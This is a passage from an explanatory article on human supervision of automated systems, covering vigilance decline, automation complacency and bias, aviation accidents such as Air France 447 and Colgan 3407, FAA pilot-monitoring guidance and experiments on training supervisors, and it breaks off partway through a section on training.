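# Human supervision of automated systems: handoffs, monitoring, and whether presence counts as oversight

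## What a supervisor of an automated system does, and why watching is hard

In human supervision of automation, a machine does the work while a person remains responsible for watching it, correcting it or approving its output. Airline pilots supervise autopilots, plant operators supervise control systems, and reviewers supervise software that drafts documents or sorts cases. This arrangement assumes that a person who is present will notice when the machine goes wrong. On the night of December 29, 1972, the crew of an Eastern Air Lines L-1011 near Miami left the autopilot to hold their altitude while they tried to work out why a landing-gear light had not come on. The autopilot stopped holding altitude, and the plane crashed into the Everglades before anyone in the cockpit reacted to the descent. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019), a review for the American research organisation MITRE,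 cites the accident as an example of distraction by another task, which it gives as the most common reason pilots fail to monitor automated systems.

A supervisor is anyone responsible for watching, correcting or approving what an automated system does, whatever their job title. These tasks call on different abilities. The supervisor watches while the system works normally and has to notice when something goes wrong. They then have to diagnose the fault, which may lie in the machine, in a sensor, or in their own understanding of what the machine is doing. If the machine cannot carry on, the supervisor does the work manually or passes the problem to someone else, as a junior plant operator does by calling a more experienced one. Some supervisors also approve the machine's proposals, which take effect only if a person accepts them. Most of the other tasks depend on detection, so even a superb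 pilot cannot use their flying skill to correct a descent they have not noticed.

People in the field sort these arrangements by how directly the person is involved in each decision. A supervisor in the loop approves every decision, like a doctor who must sign each prescription that a program suggests. A supervisor on the loop lets the machine act and steps in when needed, like the operator of an automated chemical plant. The blog series *AI and the ironies of automation* describes another example, in which a person monitors AI agents doing office work and may intervene. A supervisor over the loop sets the rules and checks overall results, like a plant manager who sets the limits a controller must stay within and reviews the week's output.

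Kaber and Endsley's 1997 engineering scale, which Gawron reprints, makes finer distinctions. It has ten levels, from manual control to full automation, and each level assigns four functions (monitoring, generating options, selecting one, carrying it out) to the human, the computer or both. At the "rigid system" level, the computer generates the options, the human selects one, and the computer carries it out. This is roughly a person in the loop. Two levels up, at "supervisory control", the computer also selects the option and the human shares only the monitoring, which is roughly a person on the loop. A person over the loop doesn't really appear on the scale, because the scale describes who does what within a task and this person works outside it. All of these labels describe a person's role, but not whether that person catches problems.

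### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The best-known argument that the job is harder than it looks comes from *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper about process plants with some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge argues that designers who see people as unreliable and inefficient try to remove them from the system by automating everything they can. The operator is left with "an arbitrary collection of tasks" that nobody designed as a job. These tasks come down to monitoring the automatic system and, when it fails, either taking over or calling someone who can.

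Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced operators moved a process smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while inexperienced operators sent it swinging around the target. Someone who has spent years watching a machine make such changes may have lost that skill. If he takes over and the output swings, he cannot easily tell whether the plant is faulty or his own correction was clumsy. He also takes over only when something has gone wrong and unusual actions are needed, so he should be, as Bainbridge puts it, more skilled and less loaded than average.

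Diagnosis also depends on practice. People retrieve knowledge efficiently if they use it often, and they learn how a plant works by acting on it and seeing what happens. Classroom theory alone does not teach them this. Bainbridge reports a worry that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would have no way to acquire. Operators also need to know what the process is doing right now. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. A supervisor called in by an alarm does not have that time and has to act on minimal information.

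She concludes that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task". People cannot keep watching a display on which almost nothing happens, so an automatic alarm has to monitor it, and then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Managers can require the operator to log readings, but people can write down numbers without taking them in. Worse, the company installed the computer because it decides faster than a person, on more variables and by more exact criteria, so the operator cannot check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge at some higher level whether its decisions look acceptable. It is also unclear why human judgment should be good enough to overrule those decisions if it was not good enough to make them.

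All the remedies she considers have drawbacks. A computer could make its decisions by methods and at a speed that a person can follow, but it would be less efficient. Operators could run the plant by hand for a short period each shift, or practise on simulators, though no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen. She also wants automatic systems to "fail obviously", because a good controller compensates for a developing fault and so hides it until it is beyond control. The paper's last irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

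Most of this is reasoning supported by a few studies, and it applies more strongly in some settings than others. Bainbridge notes that where alarms go off throughout the day, operators get plenty of practice in controlling and thinking about the process. Her argument is strongest when failures are rare and the supervisor does little of the work between them. She also overstates one empirical premise. She cites Norman Mackworth's wartime research to say that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour, but Mackworth found a decline that was not very steep.

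### The decline of vigilance

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, looking for blips that indicated German submarines. They were trained and had good reason to care, yet the longer they watched, the more blips they missed. The Royal Air Force asked Mackworth to study the problem. He built a simulated radar display, the Clock Test, on which a pointer moved round a blank face in equal steps, one each second. About a dozen times in twenty minutes, the pointer jumped a double step, and the observer had to report it. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in the US National Academies volume *Workload Transition*, accuracy fell by about 10 percent after 30 minutes and then declined more slowly for the rest of a two-hour session.

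Later experimenters repeatedly found this "vigilance decrement". Performance typically reaches its lower level within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of the loss comes in the first 15. According to the chapter, the problem worsens when harmless events between the signals come faster or when people don't know when or where a signal will appear. Both conditions make detection slower and less accurate. People also miss more signals when signals are rare. The rate of harmless events matters for supervision because, in a working system, those events are the machine's correct outputs, and a productive machine generates them quickly.

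Measuring a supervisor's performance takes two numbers. The catch rate is the share of the machine's errors that the supervisor detects and stops. The false rejection rate is the share of correct outputs that the supervisor wrongly rejects. Each is misleading alone, because a supervisor who rejects everything has a perfect catch rate but also rejects every correct output. Vigilance researchers call these hits and false alarms. From the early 1960s they used signal detection theory, a statistical account of decisions under uncertainty, to separate two reasons why hits might fall. The observer may have lost sensitivity, which means becoming worse at telling signals from non-signals. Or the observer may tell them apart as well as before but want more evidence before reporting a signal, in which case false alarms also fall.

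Researchers still dispute which of these happens during a long watch. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, traces the disagreement to 1963, when Broadbent and Gregory concluded that observers became more reluctant to report signals, while J. Mackworth and Taylor found a loss of sensitivity. Researchers later proposed that the result depends on the speed of events, with reluctance dominating when events come slowly and lost sensitivity appearing as they come faster. The review reports recent challenges to that proposal too. Many of the studies recorded so few false alarms that a change in sensitivity is hard to establish. A simpler explanation is that observers may stop attending to the display for stretches of the watch because they look away, daydream or doze off. During those stretches they produce neither hits nor false alarms, which in the statistics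 resembles a mixture of reluctance and lost sensitivity.

The practical findings are better supported than the theory. Mackworth found that a half-hour break, an interruption such as a telephone call, or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

The clock may not closely resemble a real control room. In a series of experiments from the 1960s, J. A. Adams and his colleagues had people watch between 6 and 36 sources at once for several hours, any of which might produce a signal. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that performance declined little or not at all over time. The observers still missed many signals. So a supervisor of a complicated system may be a mediocre detector from the start of a shift and not get much worse, in which case shorter shifts would not help much.

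### Automation complacency

Unlike Mackworth's observers, who had one dull task, most supervisors have several, and monitoring the machine is the one that seems unnecessary. Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its failures warrant, usually while busy with other tasks.

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the experiment that established this. Forty people completed four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer. They tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions, and they had to catch the ones it missed. For some participants, the routine detected a constant percentage of malfunctions, either high or low. For the others, the percentage switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about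 20 minutes, the participants with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting the routine's failures than those with varying reliability.

The result is more than another case of vigilance decline, because when monitoring the systems was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently and the pattern of reliability made no difference. They were able to see the failures, but when they also had to manage tracking and fuel, their attention was on other things. The constant condition also included automation that was constantly poor. One reading is that people settle on a rate of checking early and revise it only when something about the machine's performance gives them a reason to. Steadiness itself would then do some of the harm, even when the machine performs poorly.

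Reports from working pilots fit the laboratory result. Jones and Endsley studied 143 incidents from 1986 to 1992 in the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects voluntary accounts from American aviation staff of things that went wrong. According to Gawron, failure to monitor was the largest problem, and the most frequent reason for it was distraction by another task, well ahead of over-reliance on automation. The proportions are rough, because voluntary reports cover only what people noticed and chose to disclose. Gawron also describes a simple computer experiment by Victor Riley in which a third of the pilots kept using an automated aid the whole time it was failing.

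The word "complacency" implies blame, and the reporting system's definition includes "self-satisfaction". That seems a little unfair to the people in the 1993 experiment. Someone doing three tasks at once has to neglect something, and it is sensible, up to a point, to neglect the task a machine is already doing. This is a fault only if the person checks the machine less than its failures warrant, and supervisors seldom have a standard for how much checking that is.

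### Automation bias

Complacency concerns how much a person checks, while other experiments looked at what people decide when a machine gives them advice. Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier called the pattern they found automation bias, which covers two kinds of error. A person makes an error of omission by missing a problem the machine did not flag, and an error of commission by following the machine's wrong advice, either without checking other information or despite information that contradicts it.

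*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment that measured both. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a waypoint on a map, and responded when any of four gauges went into the red. Half had an automated aid that announced each event and recommended a response. The experimenters told these students that the aid was imperfect and that the gauges and the map were always right. Over the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six others.

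Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without an aid missed 0.18 of the same six. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, even though instruments they knew to be accurate contradicted the aid on the same screen. Nearly a quarter of these students followed all six, and one followed none.

These students put the aid's reliability at roughly 81 or 82 percent, when it was 94 percent both for announcing events and for giving correct instructions. Their errors therefore did not come from overrating the aid, which counts against the common idea that telling supervisors about a system's faults will make them check it. The aid also did not free up effort for other tasks. Tracking was no better with it, and both groups found the work equally difficult.

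The aided students still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68. They gave about eleven more correct responses on the 88 events where the aid worked properly, and about six fewer on the 12 where it failed. The aid had reduced errors on ordinary events and concentrated the remaining ones in the cases the person was there to catch. An employer who counts total errors would be right to keep the aid, but the total is the wrong measure if the 12 failures are the ones that crash the aircraft.

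Participants in that experiment were undergraduates who had done only two five-minute practice runs. But in their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey found automation bias in experts as well as novices and in teams as well as individuals, and they doubted that training or instructions could prevent it.

In their review, Parasuraman and Manzey also argue that complacency and bias, which researchers had studied separately as problems of monitoring and decision-making, are different manifestations of overlapping phenomena, and that attention is central to both. Complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention, and it shows in where the person looks. When an imperfect aid gives advice or stays silent, bias shows in what the person does or fails to do. A supervisor who stops scanning the gauges is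 complacent even if nothing breaks. If a gauge then goes into the red without an alert and the supervisor misses it, the same lapse of attention has caused an error of omission.

Inattention explains errors of commission less well. A person may follow wrong advice because he never looked at the gauge, which is a failure of attention. But he may also look at the gauge, see that it disagrees, and believe the machine anyway. Skitka's group designed follow-up studies around this distinction, making the automated and ordinary information equally visible. The distinction matters for design because a more prominent gauge could help someone who didn't look but would do little for someone who looked and still believed the machine.

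### Out of the loop

Even a supervisor who notices the failure promptly may be poorly prepared to deal with it because they lack what researchers call situation awareness. Mica Endsley divides this into three levels: perceiving the relevant elements of a situation, understanding what they mean together, and projecting what will happen next. A pilot might read the fuel gauge correctly but not realize that the fuel is low for the distance remaining, and so not foresee running out.

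Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, tested whether automation erodes this awareness. They automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that reasons from rules, and varied how much control the person kept. Then the expert system failed and people had to decide for themselves. Low situation awareness went together with slower decisions after the failure, a delay that may be trivial in an office but fatal on a runway. People who had kept more control lost less of their awareness. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing, because people understand something better when they work it out than when they watch a system produce the answer. Their experiment supports a similar point Bainbridge had made about operators who arrive early to get a feel for the plant.

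"Out of the loop" has since come to cover several problems. In the 1997 paper behind the ten-level scale, Kaber and Endsley use the term for four consequences: failing to observe changes and intervene, trusting the computer too much, losing situation awareness, and losing manual skill. These can occur separately. A pilot who flies by hand every week keeps the manual skill but may not know what the autopilot did in the last ten minutes.

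If passivity is the cause, the obvious response is to leave the person something to do. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explores intermediate levels of automation, where person and computer share a task instead of one of them doing all of it. But keeping the person involved can also add work. Bainbridge mentions a study by Ephrath in which operators performed worse with computer help than without it, because they still made every decision themselves and then had to check the computer as well. Ephrath and Young found that people controlled a single simple process better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in the busier setting of a cockpit simulator. Automation seems to help most when the person is overloaded, which is also when they have the least attention to spare for checking it.

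## How airline accidents changed cockpit roles and procedures

At any moment, one of an airliner's two pilots is flying, by hand or through the autopilot, while the other supports and checks them. Their duties come partly from regulations, which bind airlines, and partly from advisory circulars, in which the regulator recommends ways to comply. Each airline then writes its own procedures. After a crash, an independent body investigates and makes recommendations, which the regulator can adopt, weaken or decline. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates. Pilots' current monitoring duties developed through this process over about fifty years.

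### Eastern 401: a crew with one problem

When an Eastern Air Lines flight descended into the Everglades in 1972, all three qualified airmen on duty were occupied with a landing-gear light. The descent most likely began when one of the pilots leaned on the control column, which released the autopilot's altitude hold but left the rest of the autopilot engaged. A chime sounded when the aircraft had drifted about 250 feet from its assigned altitude, but nobody responded. The NTSB blamed the crew's failure to monitor the flight instruments during the last four minutes.

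One of the Board's recommendations was a technical change, a warning light that would also work at low altitude. The broader response to accidents like this one was crew resource management, which trains pilots to lead, divide up tasks and speak up when something looks wrong. This addressed a real gap, since any of the three could have corrected the descent if someone had been assigned to watch the altitude while the others dealt with the light. But it treated monitoring as one part of good teamwork, and the pilot who was not at the controls was still called the "pilot not flying", which described only what he was not doing.

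### From "pilot not flying" to "pilot monitoring"

In 1994 the NTSB published a study of 37 major U.S. airline accidents that involved the flight crew and identified monitoring errors in 31 of them. In most of these accidents, a second crew member was available to catch mistakes but did not prevent the accident. Because the study covered only accidents, it does not show how often pilots miss things on flights that end safely.

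The FAA's *Standard Operating Procedures for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (AC 120-71A, 2003) made "pilot monitoring" the preferred term for the pilot who is not flying, whose assigned task is to check the flight path and the other pilot's actions. According to the circular, the old term "misses the point", because crew studies, accident data and pilots' own experience all showed how much depended on this pilot's monitoring.

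Much of that checking is done through standard callouts, fixed phrases that a pilot speaks at set points or when a value is out of limits. The other pilot then has to confirm or correct the observation. Pilots also cross-check each other's actions. One enters a value, and the other compares it with the clearance or the chart. Both practices give a supervisor a specific task, but a pilot can recite a callout without thinking about the number, just as Bainbridge's plant operators could write down readings without taking them in.

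Even after the name changed, operators' manuals did not always clearly define the two roles and their tasks, so the FAA issued a safety alert in 2015, according to 50SKYSHADES's *SAFO Addresses Pilot Flying and Pilot Monitoring Roles*. By then, three more airliners had crashed after their crews failed to monitor speed or flight path.

### Colgan 3407: a lost airspeed and a pull on the controls

On 12 February 2009, a Colgan Air turboprop was approaching Buffalo, New York, on autopilot. The crew had reduced power while the autopilot held altitude, so the aircraft slowed. Neither pilot noticed the speed falling towards the warning band on their displays. When the control column began to shake to warn of an approaching stall, the autopilot disconnected and the captain pulled the column back. The crash killed all 49 people on board and one person on the ground.

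A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle, called the angle of attack, and can no longer produce enough lift. Pilots recover by lowering the nose, even if the aircraft is already losing height, because pulling back makes the stall worse. The Colgan crew first failed to watch the speed and then reacted wrongly to the warning, and these two failures called for different remedies.

To address the monitoring failure, the NTSB asked the FAA to require every pilot training programme to specifically teach active monitoring and workload management. The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's audit *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) cites the Board's conclusion that Colgan's crew resource management course had not taught active monitoring.

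For the wrong reaction, Congress ordered better stall training in 2010, and the FAA published a rule in November 2013. Pilots would have to practise the following by hand in a simulator:

- preventing and recovering from an upset, an unsafe condition that can end in loss of control
- recovering from a full stall
- flying slowly, just above the speed at which the stall warning sounds
- flying without reliable airspeed readings
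- flying a departure and an arrival
- recovering from a bounced landing

Airlines had until 2019 to comply, ten years after the accident. The rule's requirements for monitoring were more limited. It required the pilot who is not flying to monitor the aircraft, and airlines to include monitoring in their procedures and in simulator sessions that represent normal flights. It did not require airlines to grade a pilot's monitoring, and the FAA said a standalone training event for it would be inappropriate.

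### Air France 447: four minutes and 23 seconds

Less than four months after the Colgan crash, another pilot responded to a stall warning by raising the nose. Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330, was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on the night of 1 June 2009 when it crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Searchers took almost two years to recover the flight recorders from the seabed. The BEA, France's accident investigation authority, used the recordings to reconstruct the event almost second by second in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

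The aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet with the autopilot and automatic thrust control engaged. At about 02:02 the captain went to rest, leaving two copilots. The one flying, in the right seat, had 2,936 flying hours, and the one in the left seat had 6,547. The captain gave no specific instructions for the storm area ahead and only implied which of them was in charge. Then ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, the forward-facing tubes that measure air pressure so the computers can calculate airspeed.

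| Time (UTC) | Aircraft | Pilots |
|---|---|---|
| 02:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects, followed by automatic thrust. The aircraft rolls right and the stall warning sounds twice, briefly. | The pilot flying says he has the controls and steers left and nose-up. |
| 02:10:16 | The speed on the left display has collapsed from about 275 knots to 60. | The other pilot says they have lost the speeds. The pilot flying raises the nose to 11 degrees. |
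| 02:10:18 to 02:10:25 | Fault messages appear. | The other pilot reads them out in a disorganised way. He then notices the climb and asks several times for a descent. |
| 02:10:36 | The left speed display recovers, at 223 knots. The aircraft is near 37,000 feet. | The pilot flying has lowered the nose somewhat. |
| 02:10:51 | The stall warning starts again and sounds for 54 seconds. | The pilot flying selects maximum thrust and pulls the nose up. The other pilot is calling the captain. |
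| 02:11:37 | The aircraft has passed its highest point, about 38,000 feet, and is falling. | The left-seat pilot takes control. The right-seat pilot takes it back almost at once without saying so. |
| 02:11:42 | The speed readings become invalid and the stall warning stops. The descent reaches about 10,000 feet a minute. | The captain returns. |
| 02:12:02 | Some 15 seconds later the speeds become valid and the stall warning starts again. | Both copilots say they have no valid displays. The pilot flying then lowers the nose. |
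| 02:13:32 | The aircraft is approaching 10,000 feet. | About 15 seconds later both copilots move their sidesticks at the same time. |
| 02:14:28 | The recording ends with the nose 16 degrees up. | |

The original fault was small. The left display showed the wrong airspeed for 29 seconds, the standby instrument for 54, and the right display for at most 61. The procedure for unreliable airspeed is essentially to set a pitch and thrust suited to the phase of flight and wait until the speeds make sense again. Both copilots knew they had lost reliable airspeed readings, but neither called for the procedure. No message on their screens stated plainly that the computers had detected inconsistent airspeeds. The copilots had to infer this from the disconnected autopilot and a list of the consequences.

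The left-seat pilot noticed the climb late. The BEA judged that the corrections he called out were imprecise but would have been sufficient in the short term, and the recorder data support this. Two seconds before the long stall warning began, the nose was down to about 6 degrees, the rolling was under control, and the angle of attack was slightly below 5 degrees. Then the pilot flying pulled up again. A monitor can notice an error and call it out without stopping it, and here his attention was split between the flight path, the fault messages and the call for the captain.

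Neither copilot mentioned the stall warning, and the investigators offered several possible reasons. The two brief warnings at the start may have made the later one seem false. Nothing on the displays confirmed it, because the markings for the limit speeds had disappeared. The shaking of the airframe may also have misled the copilots, whose training had linked it to flying too fast as well as too slowly, although on an A330 it occurs only near a stall. The computers discard the angle of attack when measured speed falls below 60 knots, which stops the stall warning. The warning therefore stopped while the aircraft was deeply stalled and returned after the pilot had correctly lowered the nose. A pilot relying on the warning would have concluded that lowering the nose was wrong.

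The BEA's explanation relies heavily on startle. The disconnection "completely surprised" the pilots during a quiet cruise, and the investigators listed poor management of the startle effect, and the strong emotion it produced, among the factors that weakened the sharing of tasks. Confusion made the two men cooperate worse, which made the situation harder to understand. The BEA reconstructed this from voices and control inputs, and nobody can check what either pilot believed. Its wider criticism does not depend on that reconstruction. The safety case for losing airspeed data assumed that any crew would first steady the aircraft and then quickly identify the right procedure. This crew never steadied the aircraft, so they had no chance to work out what was wrong and find the procedure.

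The copilots of Air France Flight 447 had not been trained to fly by hand at high altitude or to handle unreliable airspeed readings there. All three pilots had practised for unreliable airspeed in a simulator during the previous season, but the copilots had never done so at high altitude. In thin air, an aircraft has less margin between its cruising speed and a stall, and it needs small, measured control inputs. The French accident investigation agency, the BEA, noted that the copilots' training met the regulations, so the gap was in the regulations. It recommended that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) require regular exercises in hand-flying an approach to stall and a recovery, including at high altitude. EASA has since added upset prevention and recovery to its training requirements, and the American rule of 2013 covers both stall recovery and the loss of reliable airspeed.

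After earlier icing events, Airbus and Air France had already decided to replace this model of probe, and the airline modified its first aircraft on 30 May 2009, two days before the accident. EASA had reviewed the same events and chosen not to require the replacement.

### Asiana 214: an autothrottle that was not controlling speed

On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 approached San Francisco too low and too slow and hit the seawall short of the runway. Three passengers died. The pilot flying had selected an autopilot mode that started climbing the aircraft, so he pulled the thrust back to idle and disconnected the autopilot. This switched the autothrottle to a mode that left the thrust at idle. The pilots expected the autothrottle to maintain the chosen speed, as it normally does, and none of them noticed in time that it was not doing so.

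According to the inspector general's audit, the NTSB found that the crew did not properly understand the automation, let the speed decay through poor monitoring, and failed to carry out a proper go-around (abandoning the landing and climbing away). The Board recommended, among other things, that Asiana let its pilots fly by hand more often. Nothing on the aircraft had broken, and the autothrottle was working as Boeing had designed it, which makes the accident a purer case of misunderstanding than Air France 447. Checking that the autothrottle was switched on would not have been enough, because the pilots also needed to know which mode it was in and whether the speed was holding.

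### The flightpath management guidance of 2022

The FAA had known about this sort of confusion since 1996, when one of its teams reported that crews had trouble managing automation and keeping track of the aircraft's state. An industry and government group updated that work in September 2013, two months after the Asiana crash. The Air Carrier Training Aviation Rulemaking Committee then made detailed proposals in *ACT ARC Recommendation 16-4*, which named Colgan 3407, Air France 447 and Asiana 214 as the leading examples of monitoring failure. The committee agreed with an earlier industry guide that telling pilots to pay more attention would not work, much as Mackworth had found with his observers. It wanted airlines to teach pilots to recognise the moments in a flight when an error is most likely and to keep other work away from those moments.

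In January 2017 the FAA put monitoring into the title of its main circular on cockpit procedures, *Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers*. The committee's proposals led to *Flightpath Management* (AC 120-123), which the FAA issued in November 2022 after a public draft that February. It brings hand flying, automation, monitoring and energy management (the control of speed and height together) under the principle that the crew's first job is always to keep the aircraft on a safe path.

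Under the guidance, one pilot flies and the other monitors, but both are responsible for watching the flight path. The pilot flying keeps that role even when the autopilot is on, and should hand over control before doing anything distracting. The pilot monitoring handles the radio and other side tasks. Each pilot must know where the aircraft should be going and be able to fly it there by hand.

If the aircraft leaves its path, the pilot monitoring first points out the deviation, then proposes a correction, and finally, if necessary, takes the controls. Many airlines use a "two-challenge rule" for the last step, under which the monitoring pilot takes over if the other has not responded to two successive challenges. The FAA gives the example of an aircraft above the correct descent path. If the pilot flying answers "correcting" and does it, the monitoring pilot does nothing more. If the pilot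 flying ignores two calls, the monitoring pilot announces that he has control and abandons the approach. The rule spares a junior pilot from deciding, in a few seconds, whether the captain's silence justifies taking over.

Procedures can also interfere with monitoring. The FAA describes an airline that had its pilots make a passenger announcement when passing 10,000 feet, just when pilots tend to receive new altitudes and radio frequencies. One pilot was talking to the cabin when both should have been following the flight, so the airline dropped the announcement.

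The circular recommends that airlines encourage hand flying on ordinary flights when conditions allow, sometimes for a whole departure or arrival. It advises against monthly quotas unless scientific evidence supports them. The circular states that its guidance does not have the force of law. The regulations behind it require airlines to cover these topics in training, but airlines may meet that requirement in other ways.

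### Monitoring one altitude change

The steps below show what the pilot monitoring does during a change of altitude. They apply the FAA's recommended checks to an aircraft on autopilot at 12,000 feet. Airlines differ in the exact wording and in which pilot presses each button.

1. A controller clears the flight to descend to 8,000 feet. The pilot monitoring repeats the instruction over the radio, so the controller can correct a mishearing.
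2. The pilot flying sets 8,000 on the autopilot panel. The pilot monitoring compares the number in the window with the clearance, and at some airlines both pilots point at it and say it aloud.
3. The pilot flying selects a descent mode. Both now read the flight mode annunciator, the strip on the main display that shows which modes are engaged. Pressing a button shows only what the pilot asked for.
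4. The pilot monitoring checks that the aircraft is doing what the mode implies. The nose should drop, the altimeter should unwind, and the speed should stay where the crew wants it.
5. Paperwork and company messages wait during the descent. If the radio interrupts, the pilot monitoring goes back to the annunciator and the instruments afterwards, because a mode may have changed in the meantime.
6. A standard callout, often at 1,000 feet to go, reminds both pilots that the aircraft must soon level off.
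7. At 8,000 feet the pilot monitoring confirms that the descent has stopped, that the annunciator shows an altitude-holding mode and that the thrust has increased to maintain speed.
8. If the aircraft continues through 8,000, the pilot monitoring calls the deviation, and the two-challenge rule applies.

At each step the pilot compares what the aircraft is doing with what the crew intended, so the pilot must know beforehand what to expect. A pilot who reads the altimeter without knowing that it should show 8,000 feet won't notice an error. With this routine, the Eastern crew would have noticed their descent at the fifth step, and the Asiana crew would have noticed their idle engines by applying the last check in the seventh step to the final approach. The routine would have helped less on Air France 447, where the monitoring pilot did see the climb and the problem was what happened next.

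### Whether the rules took hold

Good written procedures are weak evidence of what pilots practise. The most direct check is the 2016 audit by the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General. Auditors visited nine American airlines, picked at random from 81, between 2014 and 2015. They obtained 19 of the airlines' initial simulator training plans, and only five specifically mentioned pilot monitoring. Eight of the nine airlines covered it through crew resource management, the approach that the NTSB had found inadequate at Colgan.

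FAA inspectors told the auditors that they did not know how to judge a pilot's monitoring except by listening for callouts. Industry experts suggested alternatives, such as testing whether a pilot detects a changed autopilot setting or a departure from the flight path. The auditors recommended that the FAA define such measures. The FAA declined to base training on metrics but promised guidance on monitoring duties by the end of January 2017, and delivered it that month with the revised circular. Guidance on duties alone does not address the auditors' argument that pilots concentrate on the skills they expect an examiner to test.

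FAA officials estimated that pilots use automation for 90 percent of flight time but had no industry-wide data to confirm it, and only two of the nine airlines had analysed how much their own pilots used the autopilot. Two airlines discouraged hand flying in normal conditions, even though the FAA had urged airlines in 2013 to promote it. One instructed its pilots to use the highest level of automation. A pilot who examined others on the FAA's behalf said most candidates turn the autopilot on as soon as they can, to avoid making a mistake while being graded.

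The audit covered only nine airlines, and an airline whose training plan never uses the words "pilot monitoring" may still teach it well. The auditors examined documents and interviewed people but did not measure how many errors pilots caught. They also finished before the 2013 rule took full effect and seven years before the flightpath guidance. Their evidence shows that in 2015, twelve years after the FAA renamed the role, many airlines had not built it into their simulator training, but it does not cover what happened after 2019.

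Regulators elsewhere shared the concern. A working paper submitted to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO, 2019), which sets global standards, proposed that ICAO develop recommendations for maintaining pilots' hand-flying skills and that member states identify and counter dependence on automation.

Airline flying has become much safer since 1972, but too much changed at once for the accident record to show that any single rule adopted after a crash was responsible. After Air France 447, for example, airlines replaced the vulnerable airspeed probes while regulators were revising stall training. If fewer crews now lose control after an airspeed failure, that may be because they meet fewer such failures, rather than because they handle them better. Cockpit displays, warning systems and simulators also improved over the same decades. The inspector general's auditors credited the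 American safety record to design, training and operational use together.

Fatal crashes are also so rare that a few years of data before and after a rule contain only a handful, and one crash more or less can reverse the apparent trend. Rules that airlines phase in over six years, or adopt voluntarily, have no single start date to use for a before-and-after comparison. A better test would be to count how often pilots catch errors on ordinary flights or in a simulator, with and without a given procedure.

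The procedures also assume a second pilot. Some in the industry now argue that automation would allow airlines to fly with fewer pilots in the cockpit, at least for part of a flight. An information paper submitted to ICAO (2025) in August 2025 disputed that this could be done without compromising safety and defended the two-pilot minimum. A second pilot does not guarantee safety, since experiments have found automation bias in teams as well as individuals. But a pilot alone in the cockpit has no one to make the second challenge or take the controls.

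## Training supervisors: what has been tested and what it changed

After the Colgan 3407 and Air France 447 crashes, regulators put much of their effort into what pilots practise. Such training is useful only if it changes what a supervisor does when the machine fails, which is hard to measure. Evaluators can much more easily ask trainees whether they liked the course or test what they know about automation bias. They can also watch how trainees behave in a simulator. The most important outcome is fewer errors and accidents in service, but evaluators seldom have enough cases to measure it.

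A good result on one of these measures does not guarantee a good result on the others. The students in Skitka's first experiment knew their automated aid made mistakes, and even overestimated how many, yet followed most of its wrong instructions.

### Telling people to check

Skitka's group tried some cheap remedies in a second experiment. They had 144 students, working alone or in pairs, fly four simulated flights with the same kind of aid, which again missed six events and gave six wrong instructions. The experimenters repeated their warning about the aid and varied the rest of the training:

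- Some students heard that they *could* check the aid's instructions against the gauges and the map.
- Others heard that they *must* check every instruction.
- A third group also had to check every instruction, but first learned that people tend to rely too much on such aids. The experimenters explained errors of omission and commission to them and how to avoid both.

For half of the participants, the word "Verify" also appeared with every instruction the aid gave.

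Only the explanation of automation bias clearly reduced errors, and only errors of commission. Students who could check followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong instructions, and those who had to check followed 3.31. Those who had learned about the bias followed 2.59, about a third fewer than the first group but still more than two in five. The "Verify" prompt had no detectable effect. None of these measures reduced errors of omission, which averaged 1.85 out of six.

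A likely reason for the difference is that a wrong instruction gives the student something to check. When the aid misses an event, nothing on the screen reminds a busy student of the training. The student has to keep looking at the gauges while tracking a target, and knowing about omission errors does not free up attention for that. The students flew right after the training, so the experiment does not show whether the one improvement would have lasted.

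AI literacy courses, which teach people how AI systems work and where they fail, take a similar approach. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a selective review of research on doctors who use AI for diagnosis, cites a trial in which an AI model's wrong advice still misled physicians who had received such training. To find out whether the training helped at all, researchers would need to compare these physicians with untrained ones who saw the same wrong advice.

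### Adding a second person, and teaching crews to work together

The same experiment tested whether two people make fewer monitoring errors than one. In each of the 48 pairs, both students were responsible for watching for events. The pilot also tracked the target and pressed all the buttons, while the co-pilot worked through two-digit multiplication problems, which stood in for navigation and radio work. The pairs made about as many errors of omission and commission as the 48 students who worked alone. An experiment of this size could miss a small benefit, but adding a second person did not come close to halving the errors.

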